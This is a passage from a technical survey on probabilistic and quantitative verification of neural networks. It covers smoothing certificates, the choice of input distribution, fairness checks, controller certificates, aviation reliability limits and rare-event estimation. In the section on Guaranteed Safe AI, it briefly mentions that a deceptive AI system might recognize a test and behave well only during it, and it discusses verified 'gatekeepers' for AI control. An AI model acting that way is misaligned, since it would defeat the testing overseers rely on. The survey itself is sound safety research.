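The guarantee does not apply to f, which may still misclassify images inside the radius, so a user has to deploy g and take a vote on every input. With 100 copies, a vote took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but g returned no answer for 12% of images. Computing a certified radius with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per image. The base network also has to classify noisy images well, which usually requires training it on them.

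Zhao doesn't count smoothing as a measure of probabilistic robustness because its final result is a safe distance. But the proof of that distance depends on a statistical bound on a probability, so even someone who cares only about attackers may need probability bounds. In 2019, smoothing was the only method that had certified safe distances for full-size ImageNet images. Although the worst-case view can explain why researchers wanted proofs about every input, it doesn't justify neglecting methods for bounding probabilities.

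### What certificates achieve now

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius no smaller than required. Recent gains come largely from denoising. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. They also train the classifier on cases where the denoiser makes especially harmful mistakes.

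| Radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer results come from only 100 test images, so each could be off by about nine percentage points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The radii are still small. A change of length 3.0, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color image, alters each value by about two brightness levels out of 255. Certification has also become faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speedup from a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network.

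*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling. It scales up Lipschitz-based certification, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, to models with a billion parameters. It rejects smoothing for security-critical uses because smoothing has a small chance of giving a false certificate, usually below 0.1%, and needs thousands of runs per image. The number of runs is the more serious drawback, because the chance of a false certificate can be made much smaller with little loss of radius. With 100,000 copies that all agree, reducing that chance from one in 1,000 to one in a billion lowers the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

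No certificate, whether statistical or certain, makes a system secure by itself. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate gives a distance within which the label cannot change, but does not show that the label is right. If an attacker alters an image before it reaches the network, the certificate may be for the wrong label. A limit on the size of a change may also not cover a rotated image, and a malware author can rewrite a program as much as necessary, provided it still works. Carlini and colleagues likewise call the small-change model "highly limited", but defend it as a minimum test because a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. A worst-case proof therefore depends on which changes someone chose to include, much as a violation probability depends on the input distribution.

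## Where the input distribution comes from

A sound bound on the violation probability is guaranteed only for the stated input distribution. Analyzing the network cannot show that its inputs in use will follow this distribution, so someone has to choose the distribution or estimate it from data. A yes-or-no proof needs only a set of inputs, which is usually easier to agree on. This may explain part of the lag, since a tool that computes probabilities is of little use without an input distribution.

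The choice of distribution can change the answer enormously. In the two-input example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), the violation probability is 0.125 if the inputs are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose instead that each input has a density of 2x, which makes values near 1 more common. The violation probability is then

∫ 2x · (1 − (1.5 − x)²) dx, from x = 0.5 to x = 1,

which is 0.344. With a density of 2(1 − x), which favors values near 0, it is 0.010. The network and the range of possible inputs are the same, but one probability is 33 times the other.

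The violation probability also depends on how the inputs vary together, even when the distribution of each input is fixed. If x1 and x2 are both uniform and always equal, the violation probability is 0.25. If x2 always equals 1 − x1, both are still uniform, but their sum is always 1 and the network never fails.

### What published work assumes

For ACAS Xu, Boetius et al. and Marzari both assume a uniform distribution over a box of inputs. This requires no data, but it makes every combination of distance, angle and speed in the box equally likely. It also doesn't account for how often aircraft enter the box. Property 2 applies only when the network's own aircraft flies at about 780 miles per hour or more and the intruder at 41 or less, which must be very rare. An engineer therefore can't convert a violation rate on this box into failures per flight hour without data on real encounters.

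Even "uniform" is ambiguous, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. ACAS Xu describes the intruder's position by distance and angle. If distance is uniform, the intruder is as likely to be between 10 and 11 miles away as within one mile, although the outer ring covers 21 times the area. A uniform distribution over positions on a map would give a different violation probability, and there is no purely mathematical reason to prefer either one.

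For images, researchers usually add random noise to one picture at a time. The result covers only noisy versions of that picture, but the failure rate in use also depends on which pictures the camera takes. If a network meets its noise requirement on all of 30 randomly chosen images, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that it misses the requirement on no more than about 21% of images.

The noise is usually independent from pixel to pixel, unlike fog, blur or a change in lighting. Assuming independence can make the result much more favorable. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, independent changes of up to 0.01 per pixel mostly canceled out, so the linear lower bound was practically certain to stay positive. If all the pixels instead brighten or darken together by one random amount in the same range, each pixel has the same distribution as before, but the bound drops below zero 31%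 of the time.

### Models of a population

In fairness verification, researchers do have data to build a distribution from. Demographic parity usually requires the acceptance rate for disadvantaged applicants to be at least 80% of the rate for advantaged applicants. Those rates depend on who applies, so a verifier needs a model of the population.

FairSquare's benchmark tests its three small neural networks on three such models. One treats all the attributes as independent, and the other two are Bayesian networks, which let some attributes depend on others. The difference matters because an independent model removes any connection between a person's sex and the other attributes.

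Suppose a classifier accepts everyone who works more than 40 hours a week, which 30% of women and 50% of men do. The ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates is 0.6, so the classifier fails. If the population is half women, a model with independent attributes gives both sexes the overall rate of 40%, so the ratio is 1 and the classifier passes. A verifier could prove either result with certainty, depending on which distribution it was given. Any classifier that doesn't use sex as an input passes under the independent model.

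MiniACSIncome has a more realistic population. Boetius and colleagues fitted one Bayesian network to eight variables from US census data and used it for all eight instances. In the smaller instances, the classifier receives only some of these variables, but the Bayesian network still models all eight.

This makes PV's bounds certain only relative to a fitted model. The census data are a sample, and a Bayesian network simplifies the relationships in them. Near the threshold, small errors in the model can change the result. If the model gives acceptance rates of 25% and 30%, the ratio is 0.83 and the classifier passes. If the true rates are 24% and 31%, the ratio is 0.77 and it fails. A complete bound for the real population would have to include the uncertainty in the model, which would make it a statistical bound.

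Populations also differ by place. Frances Ding and colleagues, who created the underlying dataset in 2021, found that a classifier trained on data from one US state could be noticeably less accurate or less fair in another. An auditor with suitable records can run the classifier on them and compare the acceptance rates. This avoids errors from fitting a model of the population, though the records still have to represent the people the classifier will be used on.

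Dependency fairness, a yes-or-no alternative, requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. Boetius and colleagues consider it insufficient because a developer can satisfy it just by withholding that attribute from the network. Quantitative methods are ahead in this area partly because the yes-or-no question is a poor substitute for the quantitative one.

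### Controllers with a noise model

Engineers who build control systems often have a better starting point, because they can measure how noisy a sensor is. But a controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. The relevant probability is the chance that the system ever reaches an unsafe state, such as a robot falling off a cliff.

A supermartingale certificate can bound this probability without simulating the future. It is a function V that assigns a number of at least zero to every state and meets two conditions:

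- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state s is then at most V(s). V is like a gambler's money. A gambler who starts with 5 cents, can't go into debt and never has favorable odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a dollar. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at a dollar and expect to have more than 5 cents.

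Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, use small neural networks as certificates to verify short programs that make random choices. They train each certificate on sample states, then use the solver Z3 to look for any state where it breaks a condition. If Z3 finds one, they add it to the samples and retrain. The final bound is sound because Z3 has checked every state.

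They tested 17 programs and compared their neural certificates with linear ones, which an existing method can compute in under half a second. The linear method found no certificate for four of the programs. On six others, the neural certificates gave clearly better bounds, in one case lowering the bound on the probability that a robot falls off a cliff from 45% to less than 6%. On the seven simplest programs, the linear bounds were slightly better.

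One of the programs is simple enough to analyze by hand. A robot starts at position 10 and at each step moves either 1 forward or 2 back, with equal probability. It stops when its position is below 0, and any position above 100 is hazardous. The linear certificate bounds the probability of reaching the hazard at 0.0991, and the best neural certificate at 0.0268. However, this function also meets both conditions:

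V(x) = 1.618^(x − 100)

The base is the golden ratio, for which 0.5 · 1.618 + 0.5 · 1.618^(−2) = 1, so the expected value stays the same at each step. At x = 10, V is about 1.5 × 10^(−19). The published bounds are correct but looser by about 17 orders of magnitude. The neural certificate had only three neurons, so it consisted of a few straight pieces and couldn't closely approximate an exponential curve.

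The robot's bound also depends heavily on the noise model. If the probability of moving forward is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the best certificate of this exponential form gives a bound of about 2 × 10^(−8). At 0.65 the bound is 0.012. An engineer who underestimated this probability could have a valid proof that the risk is negligible, even though the robot had a real chance of reaching the hazard.

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also studies systems whose controller is a neural network. Its tool, UniQQ, first looks for a certificate that rules out failure under every possible sensor error. If it can't find one, it looks for certificates that give lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe.

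They tested UniQQ on four standard control tasks, adding a separate uniform error to every sensor reading. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, UniQQ proved that the system always stays safe with errors of up to 0.01. It could not prove this for errors of up to 0.03, and 207 simulated runs reached an unsafe state. A yes-or-no tool would have nothing useful to add here, but UniQQ could still bound the probability of failure. In all four tasks, its bounds enclosed the simulated failure rates. Finding a certificate for a lower bound took 5 to 39 minutes on average, depending on the task.

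With enough noise, almost any system eventually fails, and the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever approaches zero. Zhi and colleagues therefore also bound the probability over a limited number of steps T. They allow the expected value of the certificate B to rise by up to c at each step, and require it to be at least λ in every unsafe state. Then

P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (B(s0) + c·T) / λ

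where s0 is the starting state. With B(s0) = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the system stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.89.

These results also assume that sensor errors are independent from one step to the next, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sensor that drifts and reads too high for an hour. Zhi and colleagues report averages over 10,000 randomly chosen starting states. Someone who can't control where the system starts would need the bound for the worst starting state, which could be much lower.

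Quantitative verification is well established for systems that engineers already describe with probabilities. Zhi and colleagues cite two mature tools, PRISM and Storm, and a 2019 competition for tools that analyze probabilistic models. Neural controllers are harder to fit into these tools. They mention an earlier attempt in which verifying only seven steps took up to 50 minutes.

When a noise model is available, the gap between the two kinds of verification is much smaller than for image classifiers. UniQQ uses nearly the same method for both, and its probability bounds cover unlimited time, while many yes-or-no tools for neural controllers cover only a fixed number of steps. But the four systems have only a few state variables. UniQQ checks a certificate by evaluating it on a fine grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Probability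 bounds therefore remain hard to compute in many dimensions, even when the distribution is known.

### Operational profiles for cameras

In reliability engineering, an operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. John Musa popularized the idea for software in 1993. For example, engineers can use a telephone exchange's logs to count how often customers make each kind of call, then test the software with calls in the same proportions.

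A camera's inputs don't come in a short list of kinds. In 2021, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed dividing the space of images into small cells and adding up the risk:

P(error) = Σ P(cell) · P(error | cell)

The operational profile estimates how often each kind of input occurs, and robustness tests estimate how often the network errs on each kind. Suppose a network errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. If the profile assumes that 10% of images are taken at night, the estimated overall error rate is 0.59%. If the true share is 20%, the actual rate is 1.08%, nearly twice the estimate, even though the tests measured the daytime and night error rates accurately.

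Estimating P(cell) directly is impractical with thousands of pixels, because almost every cell contains no examples. One workaround is to compress each image to a few numbers with another neural network and estimate their distribution, but the estimate then also depends on what the compression discards. Zhao and colleagues described their answers to the problems of scale and scarce labeled data as preliminary.

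In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues used a generator to verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained the generator to turn the aircraft's position and a few random numbers into a plausible image of the runway, then connected it to the steering network. The combined network had few inputs, so existing tools could verify it. They proved a yes-or-no property, but a probability tool could use the same construction. In either case, the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to snowy runways if the generator never produces them.

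Random testing avoids much of this difficulty. A tester can record images from the camera in use, label a random selection and count the errors, without a formula for the distribution. PV and PROVEN need one to compute the probability of a box or a linear condition. Along with the computation required, this is a practical reason why sound bounds are less common for perception. Random testing still needs recordings that cover the conditions the network will meet later, and labeling thousands of them can be expensive.

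### Bounds that cover many distributions

When nobody knows the exact distribution, a tool can bound the violation probability for every distribution in some family. There are several simple ways to do this, depending on what the user is willing to assume.

If the total variation distance between the real distribution and the assumed one is at most t, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than t, then the violation probability is at most t higher under the real distribution. If the real density is nowhere more than k times the assumed one, the violation probability is at most k times as high. If every real input lies within some distance of an assumed one, the tool can count every assumed input within that distance of a failure as a failure.

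The table applies these rules to the network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), with the uniform distribution as the assumed one.

| What the user assumes about the real inputs | Upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly uniform and independent | 0.125 |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Each value shifts by at most 0.1 | 0.245 |
| Density at most 4 times the uniform one | 0.5 |
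| Each input uniform, with unknown dependence | 0.5 |
| Only that they lie in the unit square | 1 |

The last row is equivalent to the yes-or-no question. If any input in the region fails, some distribution puts all of its probability on that input, so the highest possible violation probability is 1. This row is the natural choice when an attacker can pick the inputs.

The method by Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues, which is still untested, falls between these extremes. In 2022, Maurice Weber and colleagues showed how to bound a network's error rate on all distributions within a chosen distance of the test data. Their method needs only test results, so it works for large networks.

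The user still has to justify the size of the family of distributions. Allowing a total variation distance of 0.05 adds five percentage points to every bound on the failure probability, so no guarantee can be below 5%. If the requirement is one failure in a million, such a general limit is useless unless the assumed distribution is almost perfect. More specific assumptions can give better bounds. For example, if the only uncertainty is the share of night images, the tool can vary that share and keep the rest of the input model fixed.

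### Guarantees relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose quantitative guarantees for much more general AI systems. They want each system to come with a world model that describes how its outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never occurs or a sound upper bound on its probability. Where neither is possible, they accept an estimated bound that converges with more computing time.

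The world model takes the place of the input distribution, but it has to cover far more, including what happens after the network produces its output. A rule about the network's outputs can't express "nobody gets hurt", because that depends on these later events.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems because it assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs a system will get in use. A self-driving car may have a good record until other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A deceptive AI system might recognize a test and behave well only during it. Powerful AI will also create new situations, so the researchers recommend assuming that the distribution will change.

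"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, and level 3 consists of probabilistic models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world.

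People's behavior is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviors, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the guarantee to hold for each one. As with other bounds over a family, the set may be too narrow to include what people actually do, or so wide that it includes behavior that makes any useful system unsafe.

They also show how to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system is proved safe within the model for n steps, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

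(1 − ε)^n

Under this formula, a system that runs for a long time needs a very small error per step. If the error is one in a million per step, a proof covering a million steps guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.37.

Critics have focused on the world model. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out specific threats. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification requires a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have in a usable form.

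Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. They argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, an accurate world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong and rest on a model that people can audit.

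A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations of the world are feasible. The commenter also thought that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. This second objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model. Monitoring can show that observations no longer fit that model, which means the proof may no longer apply.

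*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority but acknowledges that formal world models "remain challenging to construct". The main test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also helped fund the work by Abate and colleagues. The program's original aims were to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

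The program has since ended its search for a team to develop specialized AI for this workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for mathematical modeling and proof instead.

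Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers an early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The program is still meant to support upper bounds on the probability of harm, with supermartingales among the possible certificates, and to apply its tools to power grids, transport and medical devices. But it is starting with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

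Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software's behavior follows from its code, and a proof can cover every input an attacker might send. It also avoids much of the difficulty with world models. Many of the program's first proofs are therefore likely to be yes-or-no proofs about ordinary software, which need no input distribution. The guarantees it plans for power grids and medical devices will be harder to provide because they will require models of demand, equipment failures and human behavior.

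## How small a probability has to be shown

People who agree on the input distribution may still disagree about how small the violation probability has to be. At 95% confidence, showing that at most one input in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, while showing that at most one in a billion fails takes about 3 billion. Whether random testing can replace a proof therefore depends largely on the required probability.

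### What aviation requires

Civil aviation has some of the strictest published limits. Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations, which covers the systems of large airplanes, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives numbers for such terms in its guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

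| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^−5 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^−7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | About 10^−9 or less |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure, 10^−9 per hour, from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, divided among 100 possible catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a failure with this rate has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because a modern aircraft has many critical systems.

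These are rates per hour, while a violation probability is usually per input. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, convert one into the other with the formula

p = −ln(1 − P) / (K·t)

where P is the failure probability allowed for a whole flight, K the number of inputs per hour and t the length of the flight in hours. If a program processes ten inputs per second and may fail with probability 10^−9 during a ten-hour flight, the limit per input is 2.8 × 10^−15. For a limit of 10^−9 in a single hour, it is 2.8 × 10^−14.

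This conversion assumes that any wrong output is a catastrophe and that every input has the same, independent chance of causing one. Neither assumption is realistic for most networks. A controller can often correct a bad output a tenth of a second later. And a network that misreads one camera image will probably misread the next one too. A system that acts only in emergencies can also fail in a much larger share of cases. If a collision-avoidance network has to act once in 10,000 flight hours, it can fail in one of every 100,000 encounters and still meet a limit of 10^−9 per hour.

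Published certificates don't come close to even this looser limit. At ten inputs per second, the threshold of 0.95 that Wang and Tsiotras used would allow 1,800 violations an hour. The narrowest interval that Li and colleagues found for an ACAS Xu network was 1.5 percentage points wide, or 1,500 times the limit of one in 100,000. They also replace the unbounded Gaussian distribution with a bounded region, and suggest one that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. Even before the tool starts dividing that region into boxes, the probability outside it could be as much as 0.001%, which is 10,000 times 10^−9.

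### Why testing seemed hopeless

Butler and Finelli argued that no realistic amount of testing could show that flight software is reliable enough. A program that fails with probability 10^−9 in a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyzed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach 2.8 × 10^−15, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system, where raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took almost 12 times as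 much total testing.

They also worked out what an observer can conclude from a program that has never failed. If the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run for another t hours after t0 hours without a failure is

t0 / (t0 + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, it must already have run that long without one.

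### Faster tests

Butler and Finelli recognized an exception for systems that receive only one input per day in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough for a limit of 10^−9 on the probability of failure per ten-hour mission. They didn't think this would help with flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second and a program typically uses most of the computer's capacity.

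Graphics processors have made this exception much more important. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran 10 billion random inputs through a small collision-detection network in about three minutes. At that speed, 3 billion tests would take less than a minute, and the roughly 10^14 tests needed to show a limit of 2.8 × 10^−14 per input would take about three weeks. An image classifier with 2 million parameters ran at 5 million inputs an hour, so 3 billion tests would take 25 days. Plain testing can therefore show that a network on its own fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs.

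Testing the system around the network takes far longer. The simulated Cessna in the SAVER experiments completed 381 runs in two hours. At that rate, 3 billion runs would take 1,800 years on one computer.

The simulator must also be extremely accurate. Suppose it omits a situation that arises once in a million flight hours, and the network always fails in it. The real failure rate is then at least 1,000 times the limit of 10^−9, however many simulated flights succeed.

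### Prior evidence

Testers seldom start from complete ignorance. They may know that the same team has built reliable systems before, or have proofs about parts of the design. Littlewood and Strigini represent such knowledge by two numbers, a and b, and the probability of another t hours without a failure becomes

((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

When a = 1, b works like extra hours of failure-free testing. A tester who runs a program for 1,000 hours without failure and wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours must therefore start with evidence equivalent to 999,000 such hours.

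A good track record doesn't provide that much. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n earlier projects. Again starting from no opinion, the probability that it will do so next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance that the next system will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough for the strictest requirements.

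Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic, arguing that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where it can, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### Backup systems

Redundancy could lower the reliability each component needs. Suppose three versions of a program vote on every output, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail on the same input about 3 times in 10^12. With one input per second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about 10^−8 per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

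Experiments suggest that independence is a poor assumption. In the best known one, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. Suppose two networks each misread 0.1% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one image in a million. But if all the errors occur in the darkest 1% of images, where each network is independently wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on one image in 10,000.

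In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby described a case where multiplying is easier to justify. They paired a complex system with a backup simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. If the complex system has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given demand, and the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on that demand is at most one in 10 million. This could suit neural networks well, because random testing could easily show that the network is reliable enough, and the backup could be a short conventional program with a yes-or-no proof that it meets its specification. The one in 1,000 figure is hard to justify, though, because the program can still be faulty if the specification is wrong.

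### What aviation guidance asks of software and networks

The FAA recognizes in its guidance that exhaustive tests of complex software may be impossible, so it accepts development assurance instead of a measured failure rate of 10^−9. Under development assurance, manufacturers follow a disciplined process for writing requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process must be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe. Even for failures that engineers can quantify, the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient.

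Other standards contain similar cautions about reliability figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance from DO-178C, the main standard for flight software, that methods for predicting reliability from development data "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

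Regulators and industry are still writing guidance on machine learning in aviation. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or collaborate with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to specific areas of aviation. The industry is developing a standard, ED-324, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026.

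Development assurance is harder to apply to a network because engineers can't trace each requirement to particular weights, as they can to lines of code in conventional software. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops networks for aircraft, identified performance guarantees as one of the main challenges in their joint work. Measured failure rates may therefore matter more for networks than for conventional software. But if regulators continue to rely mainly on the development process, manufacturers will have little reason to pay for a sound bound of 10^−9 on a network's probability of failure.

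### Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability without waiting for random sampling to find failures. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, each contained in the one before. If 10% of inputs come fairly close to a failure, 10% of those come closer still, and so on for nine stages, the probability of failure is 0.1^9, or 10^−9. Physicists devised the method around 1950 to study particles passing through shielding, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

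The method needs a score s(x) that is zero or more when the input x breaks the property and negative otherwise. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. Webb and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Draw N random inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the best 10% of them reach. If this level would be above zero, use zero.
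3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of inputs that reach the level.
4. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy by M small random steps, and reject any step that would take its score below the level.
6. Return to step 2 with the new inputs, and stop once the level is zero.

Without step 5, the method would only have copies of the same few inputs. The moves form a Markov chain, meaning each one depends only on the current position. Webb and colleagues accept or reject moves with the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule, so that the inputs gradually spread over the whole region above the level, in proportion to the input distribution.

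If the network never fails, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore also stop when the running estimate of the probability falls below a chosen minimum, and return a probability of zero.

The network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99) shows how the levels work. Its violation probability is 0.00005, and the score can be x1 + x2 − 1.99.

| Stage | Inputs that remain | Share of the previous stage | Share of all inputs |
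|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.553 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.859 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.955 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.986 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.99 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

In the ideal case, with fixed levels and independent inputs at every stage, the relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by the square of the true probability) is about

k · (1 − ρ) / (ρ·N)

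where k is the number of stages and ρ the share of inputs kept at each one. For nine stages of 0.1 and 10,000 inputs per stage, this is 0.0081, so the typical error is 9% of the true value. Plain sampling has a relative variance of about 1/(pN) and would need about 120 billion inputs to estimate 10^−9 equally well. With 1,000 random steps per input, splitting runs the network about 90 million times, over 1,000 times fewer.

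### How well splitting worked

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on the collision-detection network, which has six inputs and 500 properties with known yes-or-no answers. The network violates 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the violated properties even with 10 billion inputs each, so those eight probably have violation probabilities below one in 3 billion.

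They also compared the two methods on image classifiers.

| Network | Plain sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 10 billion inputs in 3 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Digits and CIFAR-10, two layers of 256 neurons | 5 billion inputs in 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-100, 2 million parameters | 5 million inputs in an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The estimates closely matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure, but networks with more inputs needed longer Markov chains. For handwritten digits, 250 steps per stage gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images, which have four times as many inputs, needed more steps.

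In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked a digit network while it was being trained to resist small changes to its inputs. They counted an image as robust if the estimated probability of failure fell below e^(−250), or about 10^−109, which is far below any safety requirement. They compared the results with certificates from a sound method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. The certificates give a lower bound on the share of robust images, and splitting gives an approximate upper bound. When the permitted change was 0.2 or 0.3 per pixel, the sound method ran out of memory, but splitting still produced estimates.

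### Failures that splitting can miss

Any failure that splitting finds is real, but the estimated probability is less certain because it depends on how well the Markov chains explore the inputs. Webb and colleagues point out that the estimate is correct on average only if sampling at each level is perfect and the scores vary continuously. In practice, sampling is imperfect because the chains take a limited number of steps and start from copies of the same survivors.

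Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the score rises gently to a peak just below zero at x = 0.3. The network fails only in a spike one millionth wide at x = 0.9. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 starting inputs lands in the spike. The surviving inputs then gather around 0.3, and the method returns zero instead of the true probability, one in a million. Nearly all repeated runs would return the same wrong answer, so the tiny error bars that Webb and colleagues found over 30 runs don't rule out this error.

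For this reason, splitting doesn't provide a statistical bound. Plain sampling does, even when its estimate is much less precise.

Later methods explore the input space better but don't remove this problem. In 2021, Karim Tit, Teddy Furon and Mathias Rousset used splitting to test whether a failure probability lies below a limit. They proved error guarantees for a finite number of samples, but the proof assumes ideal sampling at each level. In 2023, they used the network's gradients to guide the search towards failures. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines splitting with regression to estimate robustness over a whole range of realistic images, instead of around one image at a time.

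Importance sampling instead draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose a network with one standard Gaussian input fails when x > 6, which has a probability of about 10^−9. If we draw inputs from a Gaussian centered at 6, half of them fail, and about 700 inputs are enough for a typical error of 10%. But if the network also fails when x < −6, we will almost certainly miss those failures, and our estimate will be about half the true probability.

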